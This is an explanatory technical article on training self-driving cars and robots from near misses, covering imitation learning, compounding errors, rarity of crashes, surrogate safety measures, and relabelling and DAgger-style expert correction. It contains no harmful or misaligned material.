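# Learning from near misses: imitation learning and data augmentation for rare failures in safety-critical systems

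## Why rare failures are hard to learn and what near misses offer

Learning from near misses is a way to train self-driving cars, robots and other safety-critical systems for dangerous events that almost never appear in their data. A near miss is an event that almost became a failure, such as a car stopping a metre short of a cyclist. Engineers collect these events, create more examples by altering the recordings or simulating new ones (data augmentation), and train a system on the result, hoping it will cope when a real failure is imminent. The approach combines older work on imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert, with traffic safety research, which has counted near misses for decades because crashes are too few to study on their own.

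### Learning to act by copying

Imitation learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An expert, often a human driver, demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the policy until it behaves like the expert. Demonstrating a behaviour is often easier than writing the numerical reward that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would require. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that imitation often makes training more stable, and they trace its use in autonomous driving to 1988.

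The simplest version of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as collecting expert demonstrations, choosing a model and a loss function that measures how far the model's action is from the expert's, and minimising that loss. For a car, the data might be millions of camera images, each paired with the steering angle the driver chose at that moment. Predicting the angle from the image is ordinary supervised learning, much like labelling photographs.

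A driving policy's predictions affect what it sees next, unlike an image classifier's. Suppose a policy trained on hours of good driving steers a fraction of a degree too far towards the kerb, putting the car ten centimetres off its line. Good drivers were seldom there, so the training data contain few images from that position and little about what to do in it. The next prediction is worse, the car drifts closer to the kerb, and the images become even less like those in the training data. Covariate shift is the name for this difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy brings about when it acts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same feedback loop, in which unfamiliar states lower accuracy, which leads to more unfamiliar states.

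An open-loop test, which compares the policy's outputs with a recording, can miss the problem because the recorded car stays in its lane whatever the policy outputs. The car hits the kerb only in a closed-loop test, where the policy's actions determine what it encounters next.

### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result compactly. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the situations the expert meets. Let the task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

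cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and each first mistake can lead to nearly T more. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where the low error rate no longer applies, so in the worst case it goes wrong at every remaining step. For example, a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has T = 600. With an ε of one in ten thousand, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.06 if they had no aftereffects, but the bound allows 36. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

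This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where the cost does grow this way. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition that the learner cannot get back on track after a mistake.

Ross and colleagues also have a theorem that accounts for recovery from mistakes. If ε is measured on the situations the policy itself brings about, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. Where the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the bound grows in proportion to T. With u = 5, the bound for the one-minute drive is 0.3 instead of 36. This improvement requires an expert who can recover and a policy that has learned to act well where recovery is necessary. The classic way to train such a policy is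 expert relabelling, in which an expert supplies the right action for states the policy has reached by mistake. Near misses are another possible source of training data for recovery.

Foster and colleagues later proved that behaviour cloning can reduce the T² growth in error to linear growth when the expert is deterministic, provided it uses a logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result assumes that the same rule applies at every time step and that the class of policies being considered contains the expert's own. The second assumption can fail for vehicles. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that a human driver can read a hand gesture at an intersection that a car's perception system may not recognise. Such a car will make some mistakes however much data it gets,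 so the important question is which of them compound.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic result for continuous actions such as steering. For any method that learns only from expert data and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof rests on the idea that the same demonstrations can fit two different physical systems, and a policy that stabilises one destabilises the other. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also derives error growth that can reach 2 to the power T, doubling with every step.

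One way to limit compounding errors is to train on expert trajectories that are sufficiently "spread" over the possible states, in which case Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning is enough. Near misses widen the spread because they record experts in states they seldom reach, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a handful of them would suffice.

The effect of compounding errors depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carried out before observing again, and found that compounding errors played a large part in the results only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations. With more data, they still mattered but could not explain the results alone. They could still be a large problem for rare failures, because even an enormous driving dataset may contain fewer than 100 examples of a given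 failure.

### The curse of rarity

Recording more driving until enough dangerous events turn up works badly, and Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Neural networks usually learn from batches of examples. For each example, the training procedure computes the gradient, the change in the network's parameters that would improve its output on that example, and then it averages the gradients over the batch. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous event and a batch holds a thousand examples. About 999 batches in 1,000 contain no dangerous event. In the remaining one, the dangerous example's gradient is averaged with those of 999 ordinary examples, whose random variation obscures it.

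Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. They define the rarity r as the negative base-10 logarithm of the event's probability, so a one-in-a-million event has r = 6. Under two conditions, the variance of the usual gradient estimate is at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate that keeps only the contributions from the dangerous examples, which is a factor of at least a million when r = 6.

The theorem is a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size, because the factor of a million depends on two conditions that may not hold at the same time. The first is that the gradients of ordinary examples average out to zero, and the second is that dangerous examples have squared gradients of about the usual size. Liu and Feng regard both as simplifications, and they expect the second to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But for a driving policy,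 the first seems more plausible late in training, once the policy has mastered ordinary roads. By then, dangerous examples should produce larger gradients than usual, which makes the factor smaller.

Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception for vehicles, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. They include imitation learning among the methods this imbalance affects. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because a safer car encounters fewer of the events it still needs to learn from. One response is dense learning, which concentrates training on the critical moments.

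Rarity also makes a failure hard to measure. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) derive the relative error of an estimated probability p after N independent trials as roughly 1/√(Np). An error of 10% therefore requires N = 100/p trials, enough to expect about 100 occurrences, because a random count of 100 typically fluctuates by about 10. For an event with p = 0.0001, that is a million trials.

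Real crashes are much rarer than that. Li and colleagues put the probability of a crash at any given time step between one in a billion and one in a million, so an estimate based on about a hundred crashes needs 100 million to 100 billion independent steps. Consecutive moments of the same drive are not independent, so the same precision requires even more steps. They also cite a US death rate of 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, which works out to a hundred deaths in about 7.9 billion miles of driving. A hundred events are only enough to estimate the overall rate. An equally precise estimate for a kind of collision that makes up 1% of all crashes would need a hundred times as much driving.

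### Failures, failure types and near misses

A failure is an outcome the system must avoid, such as a collision, a departure from the road or, for a robot, a dropped load. A failure type is a class of failures that share a cause and unfold in the same way. Collisions with a car that cuts in are one type, and collisions with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van are another. The boundaries between types are partly a matter of choice. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) uses 20 categories of conflict, while *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) uses seven.

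A near miss is an event that came close to a failure, by a stated measure, but did not end in one. Researchers often use a surrogate safety measure, a quantity that scores how near an event came to a failure. The best known is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives two seconds. Guo and colleagues instead counted as a near-crash any situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, by anyone involved, close to the limits of what the vehicle can do. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* reports that different criteria can yield different numbers of near-crashes from the same recordings.

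### A dangerous state and a way out of it

A near miss can give a learning system an example of a dangerous state, which ordinary driving data lack, and often of a recovery action, which returned the vehicle to a safe state. A crash record also contains a dangerous state, but whatever the driver did either failed or came too late, so a policy that cloned the driver would learn to crash.

Guo and colleagues analysed the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded volunteers' everyday driving in instrumented cars. Drivers reacted in 95% of 760 near-crashes and in 66% of 68 crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Seacrist and colleagues used data from the much larger second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) and found that the odds of an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times higher in near-crashes than in crashes.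 Part of this gap comes from the definition, since both studies define a near-crash by an evasive manoeuvre. The timing is more informative. When drivers took evasive action while busy with a secondary task, they began braking with more time to collision left in near-crashes than in crashes. Recorded recoveries therefore tend to start from somewhat milder states than failed attempts, and a policy that learns from them may have no example for the last half-second before a collision.

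Nor does every near miss come with a usable recovery. Sometimes the other driver swerved, and the recording car did nothing worth copying.

Near misses are only modestly more common than crashes. Guo and colleagues give a ratio of roughly 10 to 15 near-crashes for every crash. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports a far lower ratio of 1.7 to one, based on 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes in about 5.5 million trip files. Under definitions this strict, near misses are at best about ten times as common as crashes. Using them could therefore reduce an imbalance of a million to one to about 100,000 to one at best, and augmentation would have to address the rest.

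### The case for learning from what almost happened

*Simulating the Unseen*, a position paper on crash prediction by Li and colleagues, makes the strongest general claim for near misses. It argues that models should learn from crashes that almost happened and from plausible ones that could have happened had circumstances differed slightly. They reason that many scenes that ended safely still carried a high probability of a crash, because someone followed too closely or reacted late. A dataset that records only "crash" or "no crash" loses this information, so they propose adding every scene whose estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold. If such near misses occur with probability α, the probability of an informative event rises from p to p + α, and the relative error falls to about 1/√(N(p + α)).

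Counting near misses along with crashes reduces the million trials needed at p = 0.0001 to about 80,000 with the 100-Car ratio of about 11 near-crashes per crash, or about 360,000 with the SHRP 2 ratio. But those trials estimate the combined rate of crashes and near misses, which is useful only for estimating the crash rate. That requires a stable ratio between the two, and Guo and colleagues found that the ratio changed with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. When they pooled the events to estimate how much various factors raise crash risk, the estimates were always more precise but always too low. They still thought pooling worthwhile for small studies, which seems right if the purpose is to find out which factors are dangerous. It is unsuitable for claims about how safe a vehicle is, because the error always understates the risk.

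The main doubt is whether near misses can reveal dangers that are not already known. Li and colleagues use a model's estimate of crash probability to decide which scenes count as near misses. If the model fails to recognize a danger, it will give the scene a low probability and leave it out. Simple measures such as time to collision have the same limitation, since they cannot flag a pedestrian the sensors never detected.

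Known near misses also cluster heavily in common types of conflict, so they include few examples of the rare ones. In the data of Seacrist and colleagues, rear-end conflicts made up 59% to 80% of at-fault near crashes, depending on the drivers' age group, and conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists made up at most about 5%. These drivers were also human, and in 68% of near crashes they were doing something besides driving, such as eating or using a phone. By contrast, the causes that Liu and Feng list for automated vehicles include misidentifying an unknown object, and near misses by human drivers may offer little help with that kind of error.

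Guo and colleagues found no contributing factors that occurred in crashes but never in near-crashes. This offers some reassurance, but not much, because the study included only 68 crashes. They also conceded that their frequency data could hardly test directly whether the two have the same causes. Li and colleagues propose filling gaps in the data with generated scenes, but acknowledge that simulators tend to vary conditions independently and so miss dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road with late braking and poor visibility. Settling the matter requires testing on a type of failure that developers have kept out of both training and augmentation.

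### Why driving dominates the evidence

Driving is one of the few fields with all the data and tools this research needs. Near crashes do not appear in police reports, as Seacrist and colleagues point out, so studying them requires vehicles that record continuously. Road safety agencies funded such studies long before anyone wanted the data for training policies. SHRP 2 alone followed some 3,100 drivers over about 33 million miles. Researchers can also check their results against official databases with millions of crash records, and they have many traffic simulators in which a policy can fail without hurting anyone.

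Even so, the recordings most used for developing self-driving cars were not made with failures in mind. The real-world datasets nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse 2 and KITTI all lack labels for crashes or near misses, according to a survey by Li and colleagues. Anyone who wants to train on near misses from these datasets has to find them first.

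## Finding near misses and checking that they resemble failures

To extract near misses from driving logs, engineers choose a surrogate safety measure, set a threshold, remove false alarms, and separate events the vehicle could have escaped from those it could not. Each choice favours some kinds of danger over others, so engineers also need to check the near misses they collect against real failures.

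### Measuring how close an event came

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed, and it assumes that both keep their present speed and path. It works well when one car is catching up with another, but it misses the danger when a car follows one metre behind another at the same speed. The gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite, even though light braking by the lead car could cause a crash.

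Post-encroachment time is a suitable measure when paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where they cross and the other entering it. If a car enters that area 0.8 seconds after a cyclist leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about what would have happened next, but it cannot distinguish a driver who braked hard from one who was lucky.

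The deceleration needed to avoid a crash gives more weight to speed. For a closing speed v and a gap d, it is v²/(2d), the constant deceleration that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out. The formula assumes that braking starts immediately and that the other vehicle keeps its speed.

Suppose a truck is closing on a car at 10 m/s. At a gap of 12 metres, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds and the truck needs to brake at 10²/(2 × 12) = 4.2 m/s². At 6 metres, the time halves to 0.6 seconds and the required deceleration doubles to 8.3 m/s².

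*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied thresholds to both measures in tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planner, the software that chooses its path. It counted a near miss when the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, and called a failure unavoidable when the deceleration needed exceeded 7.0 m/s², more than the truck's brakes can deliver. By these thresholds, the truck in the example can still brake in time at 12 metres but not at 6. The table adds two other closing speeds.

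| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed | Can the truck brake in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.2 s | 0.8 m/s² | Yes, gently |
| 10 m/s | 12 m | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² | Yes, firmly |
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 0.6 s | 8.3 m/s² | No |
| 25 m/s | 30 m | 1.2 s | 10.4 m/s² | No |

Depending on the closing speed, a time to collision of 1.2 seconds can mean a gentle stop in a queue or a crash that no truck's brakes could prevent. The deceleration needed equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so a time to collision of 1.5 seconds matches the braking threshold of 7 m/s² at a closing speed of 21 m/s, about 75 km/h. Above that speed, which a truck easily reaches when it approaches a stationary car on a motorway, braking at 1.5 seconds is too late. In slow traffic, the same time threshold picks up harmless queueing. Using both measures, or a time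 threshold that rises with speed, avoids much of this problem. Neither approach accounts for steering, which can sometimes prevent a crash when it is too late to brake.

### Sorting 300 simulated runs

The truck planner was too reliable for ordinary random testing to reveal much. Warner and colleagues simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck on a highway and added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs.

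Warner and colleagues then used diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to propose more dangerous sequences of errors. It simulates a batch of sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those, and repeats. After training, 300 new runs produced nine collisions and ten near misses. They classed four of the collisions as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. On average, the time to collision crossed its threshold 2.24 seconds before impact, while the required deceleration crossed its threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact.

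Some of the four collisions called "unavoidable" might have been avoidable earlier. In a straight approach, the required deceleration exceeds any limit just before impact because the gap shrinks to zero, even if the truck had several seconds to brake. A better test would apply the formula when the other vehicle first became a hazard. Cut-ins also complicate the measurement, since a vehicle moving sideways can hit the truck without ever having been ahead of it at a measurable gap. That may be why the required deceleration never exceeded the limit in five collisions.

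All ten near misses stayed within the truck's braking limit, so they are plausible places to look for a recovery. Their number can't be used to estimate how often near misses happen on the road, because the search targeted collisions in a single scenario.

### Removing false alarms

A threshold also flags events that were never dangerous. For example, a driver may brake hard for a red light, or a sensor glitch may misplace a car for a tenth of a second and produce a very short time to collision.

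The 100-Car study used trained reviewers to remove such events. Its triggers included braking at 0.76 g (about 7.5 m/s²) and swerving around an obstacle at 0.8 g. Guo and colleagues describe how each trigger saved the video from 60 seconds before to 30 seconds after, and reviewers then decided whether it contained a real conflict. Reviewers can disagree about how serious a conflict was, so *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* provides a standard rating protocol. It also suggests that the most severe near-crashes may be the best substitutes for crashes.

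*Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) automates accident detection for roadside cameras on a motorway in Munich. Fixed rules first flag suspicious vehicle movements. An image-recognition model must then detect an accident in at least three consecutive frames with a confidence score above 0.8, which removes brief glitches. But the image model runs only after the rules have flagged something, and the rules can detect only rear-end collisions. The system can therefore discard a car that overturns on its own without running the image model on it.

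### What each source selects for

Naturalistic driving studies record people's everyday driving. In the 100-Car study, 241 drivers covered about two million miles. They received no special instructions and had no experimenter beside them, according to TRB's *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) lists 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. Only 15 of the crashes were reported to the police. Cameras missed 13 of the 82 crashes, so Guo and colleagues started from the other 69.

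The study's triggers favour events in which someone braked or swerved hard. The data also over-represent drivers who are often involved in crashes and near-crashes. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*, extracted 828 such events involving 96 of the drivers. People aged 18 to 22 made up a fifth of those drivers but accounted for 35% of the events. A policy that copied these recoveries would learn disproportionately from inexperienced drivers, who may not be the best ones to imitate.

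Dashcam collections are cheaper and can cover a wider range of conflicts. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) uses 1,000 dashcam events divided almost equally among seven types, including conflicts with pedestrians, merging vehicles and oncoming traffic. The even split helps a system learn the less common types, but it removes any information about how often each occurs. Gan and colleagues labelled every event with the manoeuvre that got the driver out of danger. This is convenient for imitation learning, but because the collection contains only successful escapes, a system cannot learn from it which manoeuvres tend to fail.

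Takeover and disengagement logs record moments when a self-driving system handed over control or a human took it. Their advantage is that they come from automated vehicles rather than human drivers. Sinha, Chand and colleagues spent more than three months turning California's reports for 2014 to 2019 into usable tables for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021). Some companies had submitted handwritten forms, and not all of them described individual disengagements. The reports include reasons and sometimes reaction times, but they lack the camera and lidar recordings (lidar measures distance with laser light) needed to train a driving policy. Companies have those recordings and can use takeovers as training labels.

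A takeover also cuts the event short, so nobody knows whether the car would have crashed, recovered or carried on safely unless engineers replay the scene in simulation. Some disengagements involve no nearby danger, such as those caused by a hardware or software fault on an empty road. The accompanying crash reports are of limited use for studying a vehicle's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues judged the automated vehicle at fault in only 12% of crashes, and 61% were rear-end collisions.

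Roadside cameras record every passing vehicle, including those with no recording equipment, and don't depend on what a car's own sensors detected. Zimmer and colleagues processed 12,290 fifteen-minute videos, about 3,000 hours, containing 831,969 vehicles. Their system found 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns, and the published dataset contains ten crash sequences. The cameras cover only one stretch of road, which in this study excludes urban junctions, where many conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists occur. They also film from above the road, so a policy that drives from on-board cameras cannot train on the images directly.

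### Whether near misses share causes with crashes

The idea that near misses reveal the causes of serious accidents goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer. In 1941 he wrote that the main causes of accidents without injury were, on average, identical to those of major injuries. The 100-Car data provide some support. Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency. Crashes and near-crashes also had similar numbers of contributing factors, averaging 2.04 and 2.14 respectively.

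Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, made the main case against assuming that near-crashes resemble crashes. He accepted that the two happened in similar surroundings. Their distributions across six weather conditions had a correlation of +0.99, where +1 would mean a perfect match. This is weak evidence of shared causes, because most driving takes place in clear weather and a sample of uneventful trips would probably match just as well. The correlation was only +0.18 for what set the events off, such as an object in the road or a vehicle crossing the driver's path, and +0.44 for the type of conflict. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of the crashes but only 7.8% of the near-crashes.

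Knipling accepts that drivers with more near-crashes also tend to have more crashes, and he sees practical value in predicting who will crash. But he argues that this link does not show that near-crashes and crashes share causes, because a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could account for most of the link. That seems right, although he calls the figure of +0.21 a correlation when it is the regression coefficient behind the 23% increase.

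Part of the mismatch in the 100-Car data arises because the study counted very minor events as crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that the definition included hitting a kerb at more than 35 mph. Kerb strikes add to the number of single-vehicle crashes, but few near-crashes involve kerbs because drivers seldom make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid one.

Figures from the larger SHRP 2 study suggest the same. Knipling and af Wåhlberg's *The Heterogeneity Principle* reports that rear-end collisions made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes but only 12% of 597 minor contacts. The paper uses this difference to show that severe crashes are different in kind from minor ones. But about half the near-crashes in the 100-Car study were conflicts with a vehicle ahead, so in this respect near-crashes may resemble severe crashes more closely than minor contacts do. The comparison is rough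 because it combines two studies and because the participant's vehicle was the one struck in some of the rear-end crashes.

The evidence from trucks is harder to explain away because the crashes it covers injured or killed someone. Knipling compared 915 safety-critical events, nearly all without a collision, with a nationally representative sample of serious truck crashes. The truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of the events and 43.8% of the crashes. Rear-end conflicts with the truck as the striking vehicle made up 43.1% of the events but only 12.3% of the crashes. The driver falling asleep was the immediate cause of 0.1% of the events and 3.8% of the crashes. A sleeping driver does not brake or swerve, so a search for sudden manoeuvres is unlikely to find these cases.

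Real crashes can be just as misleading if they are minor. In 2012, head-on collisions in which a passenger vehicle crossed the centre of the road and hit a truck made up 0.2% of damage-only truck crashes in the US but 17.7% of fatal ones. Pedestrians and cyclists were involved in under 0.1% of damage-only truck crashes but 9.1% of fatal ones. An engineer who chose scenarios by their share of minor crashes would almost entirely neglect both kinds of crash.

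The more recent *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, and researchers compared them with crashes and normal driving. The paper supports using near-crashes as substitutes for studying moderate-severity and high-severity events, but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future research. There is even less evidence for cyclists. *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes* (2020) describes the relation as unknown and still debated.

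The two sides disagree less when near misses are compared only with crashes of the same type. Knipling accepts that researchers could use hard braking to study forward collisions in traffic, and Guo and colleagues accept that crashes and near-crashes are not identical. Causes also seem to be fairly stable within broad types. Knipling and af Wåhlberg compared the causes of crashes in two national investigations, one covering trucks only. Between the investigations, the correlation was +0.67 for single-vehicle crashes and +0.75 for multi-vehicle crashes. Within each investigation, however, the correlations between single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes were negative. Near misses between two cars are therefore a poor guide to crashes in which a car leaves the road on its own.

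Near misses and crashes of the same type can still unfold differently. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, Guo and colleagues found an average of 2.93 contributing factors in crashes and 2.27 in near-crashes. Crashes may involve more complicated situations, so a policy trained on near misses could learn to handle only the easier ones.

Before training, developers can check whether near misses resemble crashes by comparing them with the available crash records for each failure type, looking at what started the event, the speeds, the road layout and the time available to react. Knipling recommends choosing the target crashes first, then selecting and weighting the near misses until the two sets match. If there are only a few crashes of a given type, the check will be weak, and it is safer to assume that the causes differ.

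Some of the disagreement matters less for training a policy than for road safety research. Guo and colleagues leave the driver's last reaction out of their definition of a cause, while Knipling points out that absent or faulty reactions account for about two-thirds of the driver errors behind serious crashes. If a crash differs from a near miss only because the driver was looking at a phone, a policy can still learn the relevant dangerous state and a way out of it from the near miss, without any information about the phone.

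### Failures that leave no near miss

A search of driving logs can overlook a near miss, most clearly when the vehicle never detects the obstacle. Suppose a self-driving car passes 30 centimetres from a pedestrian in dark clothing, and its sensors register nothing. A search based on time to collision will miss the event because the log contains no pedestrian, and a search for hard braking will miss it because the car did not brake. The car may repeat the mistake many times before it hits someone, with each near miss logged as normal driving.

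Simulation does not automatically fill this gap. Sinha and colleagues note that simulated critical events usually exclude those caused by perception errors, because simulated cars are often given the exact position of everything around them. Warner and colleagues added errors to the truck's perception, but only to the position of a vehicle it had already detected, so none of their ten near misses involves a vehicle the truck failed to detect.

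Other failures happen too suddenly to have many near misses. A burst tyre or failed brakes may leave the driver little chance of avoiding a crash. In Knipling's comparison, vehicle faults accounted for none of the safety-critical events attributed to trucks, but 4.7% of the serious crashes. A pedestrian who steps out well within a vehicle's stopping distance will also be hit unless the driver swerves or the pedestrian jumps back, so normal driving can turn into a collision with no near miss in between.

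A failure to respond can also go undetected until the crash. For example, a driver could fall asleep or a planner could stop updating its path. If the road is straight and empty, nothing comes close enough to cross a threshold.

Independent observations can recover some of these events. A roadside camera might record the pedestrian the car missed, or a second sensor's readings might conflict with the first's. Engineers can then calculate the surrogate measures from the better record instead of the car's interpretation of the scene. This works only where another sensor was present and detected the hazard. For the other events, developers have to rely on crash investigations and deliberately created failures.

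## Turning a near miss into a training target

A recorded near miss usually contains both a mistake and a recovery, and a policy should copy only the recovery. Suppose a driver looks down at her phone while travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 60 metres from a stationary queue. Two seconds later she looks up, takes half a second to react, then brakes at 5.2 m/s² and stops one metre short. At ten frames a second, the recording has 25 frames of steady driving towards the queue and 29 frames of hard braking.

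Behaviour cloning treats all 54 frames as correct. Its loss, typically the squared difference between the policy's action and the driver's, penalises the policy for braking at 50 metres, where the driver did not brake. The policy cannot discount those frames because the car's cameras film the road and don't record where the driver is looking.

Collecting more near misses can make the problem worse. A policy trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the actions recorded in similar situations. Suppose that attentive drivers 52 metres from a queue brake at 2.2 m/s² and distracted ones do not brake at all. If one approach in a hundred involves a distracted driver, the average stays close to 2.2 m/s². If engineers add near misses until they make up half the approaches, the average falls to 1.1 m/s², half the braking required.

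### Masking, relabelling and negative examples

The simplest remedy is to mask the run-up, the period in which the driver should have acted and did not. The training loss becomes

loss = Σ wₜ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

where π(sₜ) is the policy's action in situation sₜ, aₜ is the driver's action, and the weight wₜ is 0 during the run-up and 1 elsewhere. The policy still learns how to recover from 22 metres, and ordinary recordings have to teach it to brake earlier. Masking invents no data, but it throws away the information that driving steadily at 50 metres was a mistake.

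Relabelling keeps the run-up and replaces the driver's inaction with earlier, gentler braking. The deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is the distance to a point one metre short of the queue. Each label has to be calculated from the speed and distance in its own frame. Braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough 52.5 metres from the queue, but the recorded car is still doing 15 m/s at 37.5 metres, where it needs 3.1 m/s².

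The run-up to a near miss can also serve as a negative example, which marks "no braking" as wrong in those situations. A negative example alone doesn't specify whether the policy should brake, swerve or accelerate, so engineers often pair the bad action with a better one.

| Time | Gap | Driver's action | Target after masking | Target after relabelling | Use as a negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
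| 0.5 s | 52.5 m | No braking | None | Brake at 2.2 m/s² | Avoid "no braking" |
| 1.5 s | 37.5 m | No braking | None | Brake at 3.1 m/s² | Avoid "no braking" |
| 2.5 s | 22.5 m | Brake at 5.2 m/s² | Brake at 5.2 m/s² | Brake at 5.2 m/s² | None: copy the braking |

All of these remedies depend on where the run-up begins. One option is to start it when the required deceleration exceeds a comfortable limit, such as 2 m/s², which happens about 0.2 seconds into this event. A lower limit would treat some normal driving as a mistake, and a higher one would leave some of the inattention in the training data.

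### Asking an expert about the learner's mistakes

A formula can relabel a straight approach to a queue, but not a junction where a cyclist may or may not give way. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, gets the labels from an expert instead. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) describes the procedure. Engineers train a policy on expert driving. They then let the policy and the expert share control, and record what the expert would do in every situation, whoever is driving. They add these labels to the dataset, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat.

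The loss can be the same as in behaviour cloning, but the training data now includes situations the policy brings about. If the policy coasts to 37.5 metres without braking, the target for that frame is the expert's label, which is to brake at about 3.1 m/s², rather than the policy's own inaction.

In the basic version, the expert acts with probability βᵢ = λⁱβ₀ in round i, where λ is less than 1. With β₀ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the expert controls half the steps in the first round and about 3% in the fifth. The policy acts the rest of the time, even if it is about to drive into the queue, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

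Safety-gated versions of DAgger decide at each step whether the policy may act. SafeDAgger lets it act when the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's is below a threshold τ. Menda and colleagues object that a single threshold is too strict on an open road and too lax beside a wall, where even a small error can cause a crash. Their EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on the same data and also requires the variance of their actions to be below a threshold χ. Disagreement between the networks suggests an unfamiliar situation, so the expert takes control.

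This second condition assumes that experts avoid danger, so that unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous. Near misses weaken that assumption. Once the training data contain many recoveries from 22 metres, the networks may agree at that distance, and the rule could give the policy control where errors matter most. A team that trains on near misses would need to add a direct measure of danger, such as time to collision.

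### Takeovers and the problem of lateness

Labelling every frame is tedious, and people find it hard to say how far they would turn a wheel they are not holding. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) instead has a supervisor watch the policy drive and take over when necessary. The policy learns to imitate only the supervisor's actions, so training automatically excludes the policy's own actions leading up to the takeover.

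A takeover also shows that the supervisor rejected what the policy was about to do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use this information to train a value function, which scores actions in each situation. The supervisor's action gets a target of +1 and the action it replaced gets −1. In simplified form, the loss is

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_policy) + 1)²,

where Q is the predicted score. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores.

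The method also uses temporal-difference learning to pass these scores back to earlier moments, when nobody intervened. This moves each action's score towards a slightly reduced version of the next action's score. At ten steps a second and a reduction of 1% per step, a score of −1 at the takeover becomes about −0.90 one second earlier. Driving steadily towards the queue therefore gets a poor score even though the supervisor did not react until later.

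Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use a similar score to decide when to request help, so that a supervisor need not watch all the time. Their method, AIM, reverses the signs, training the score towards −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for policy actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. AIM requests help when the policy's score is above a threshold set at the top 5% of scores from its own driving, and the expert hands back control when the policy's action is close to the expert's again.

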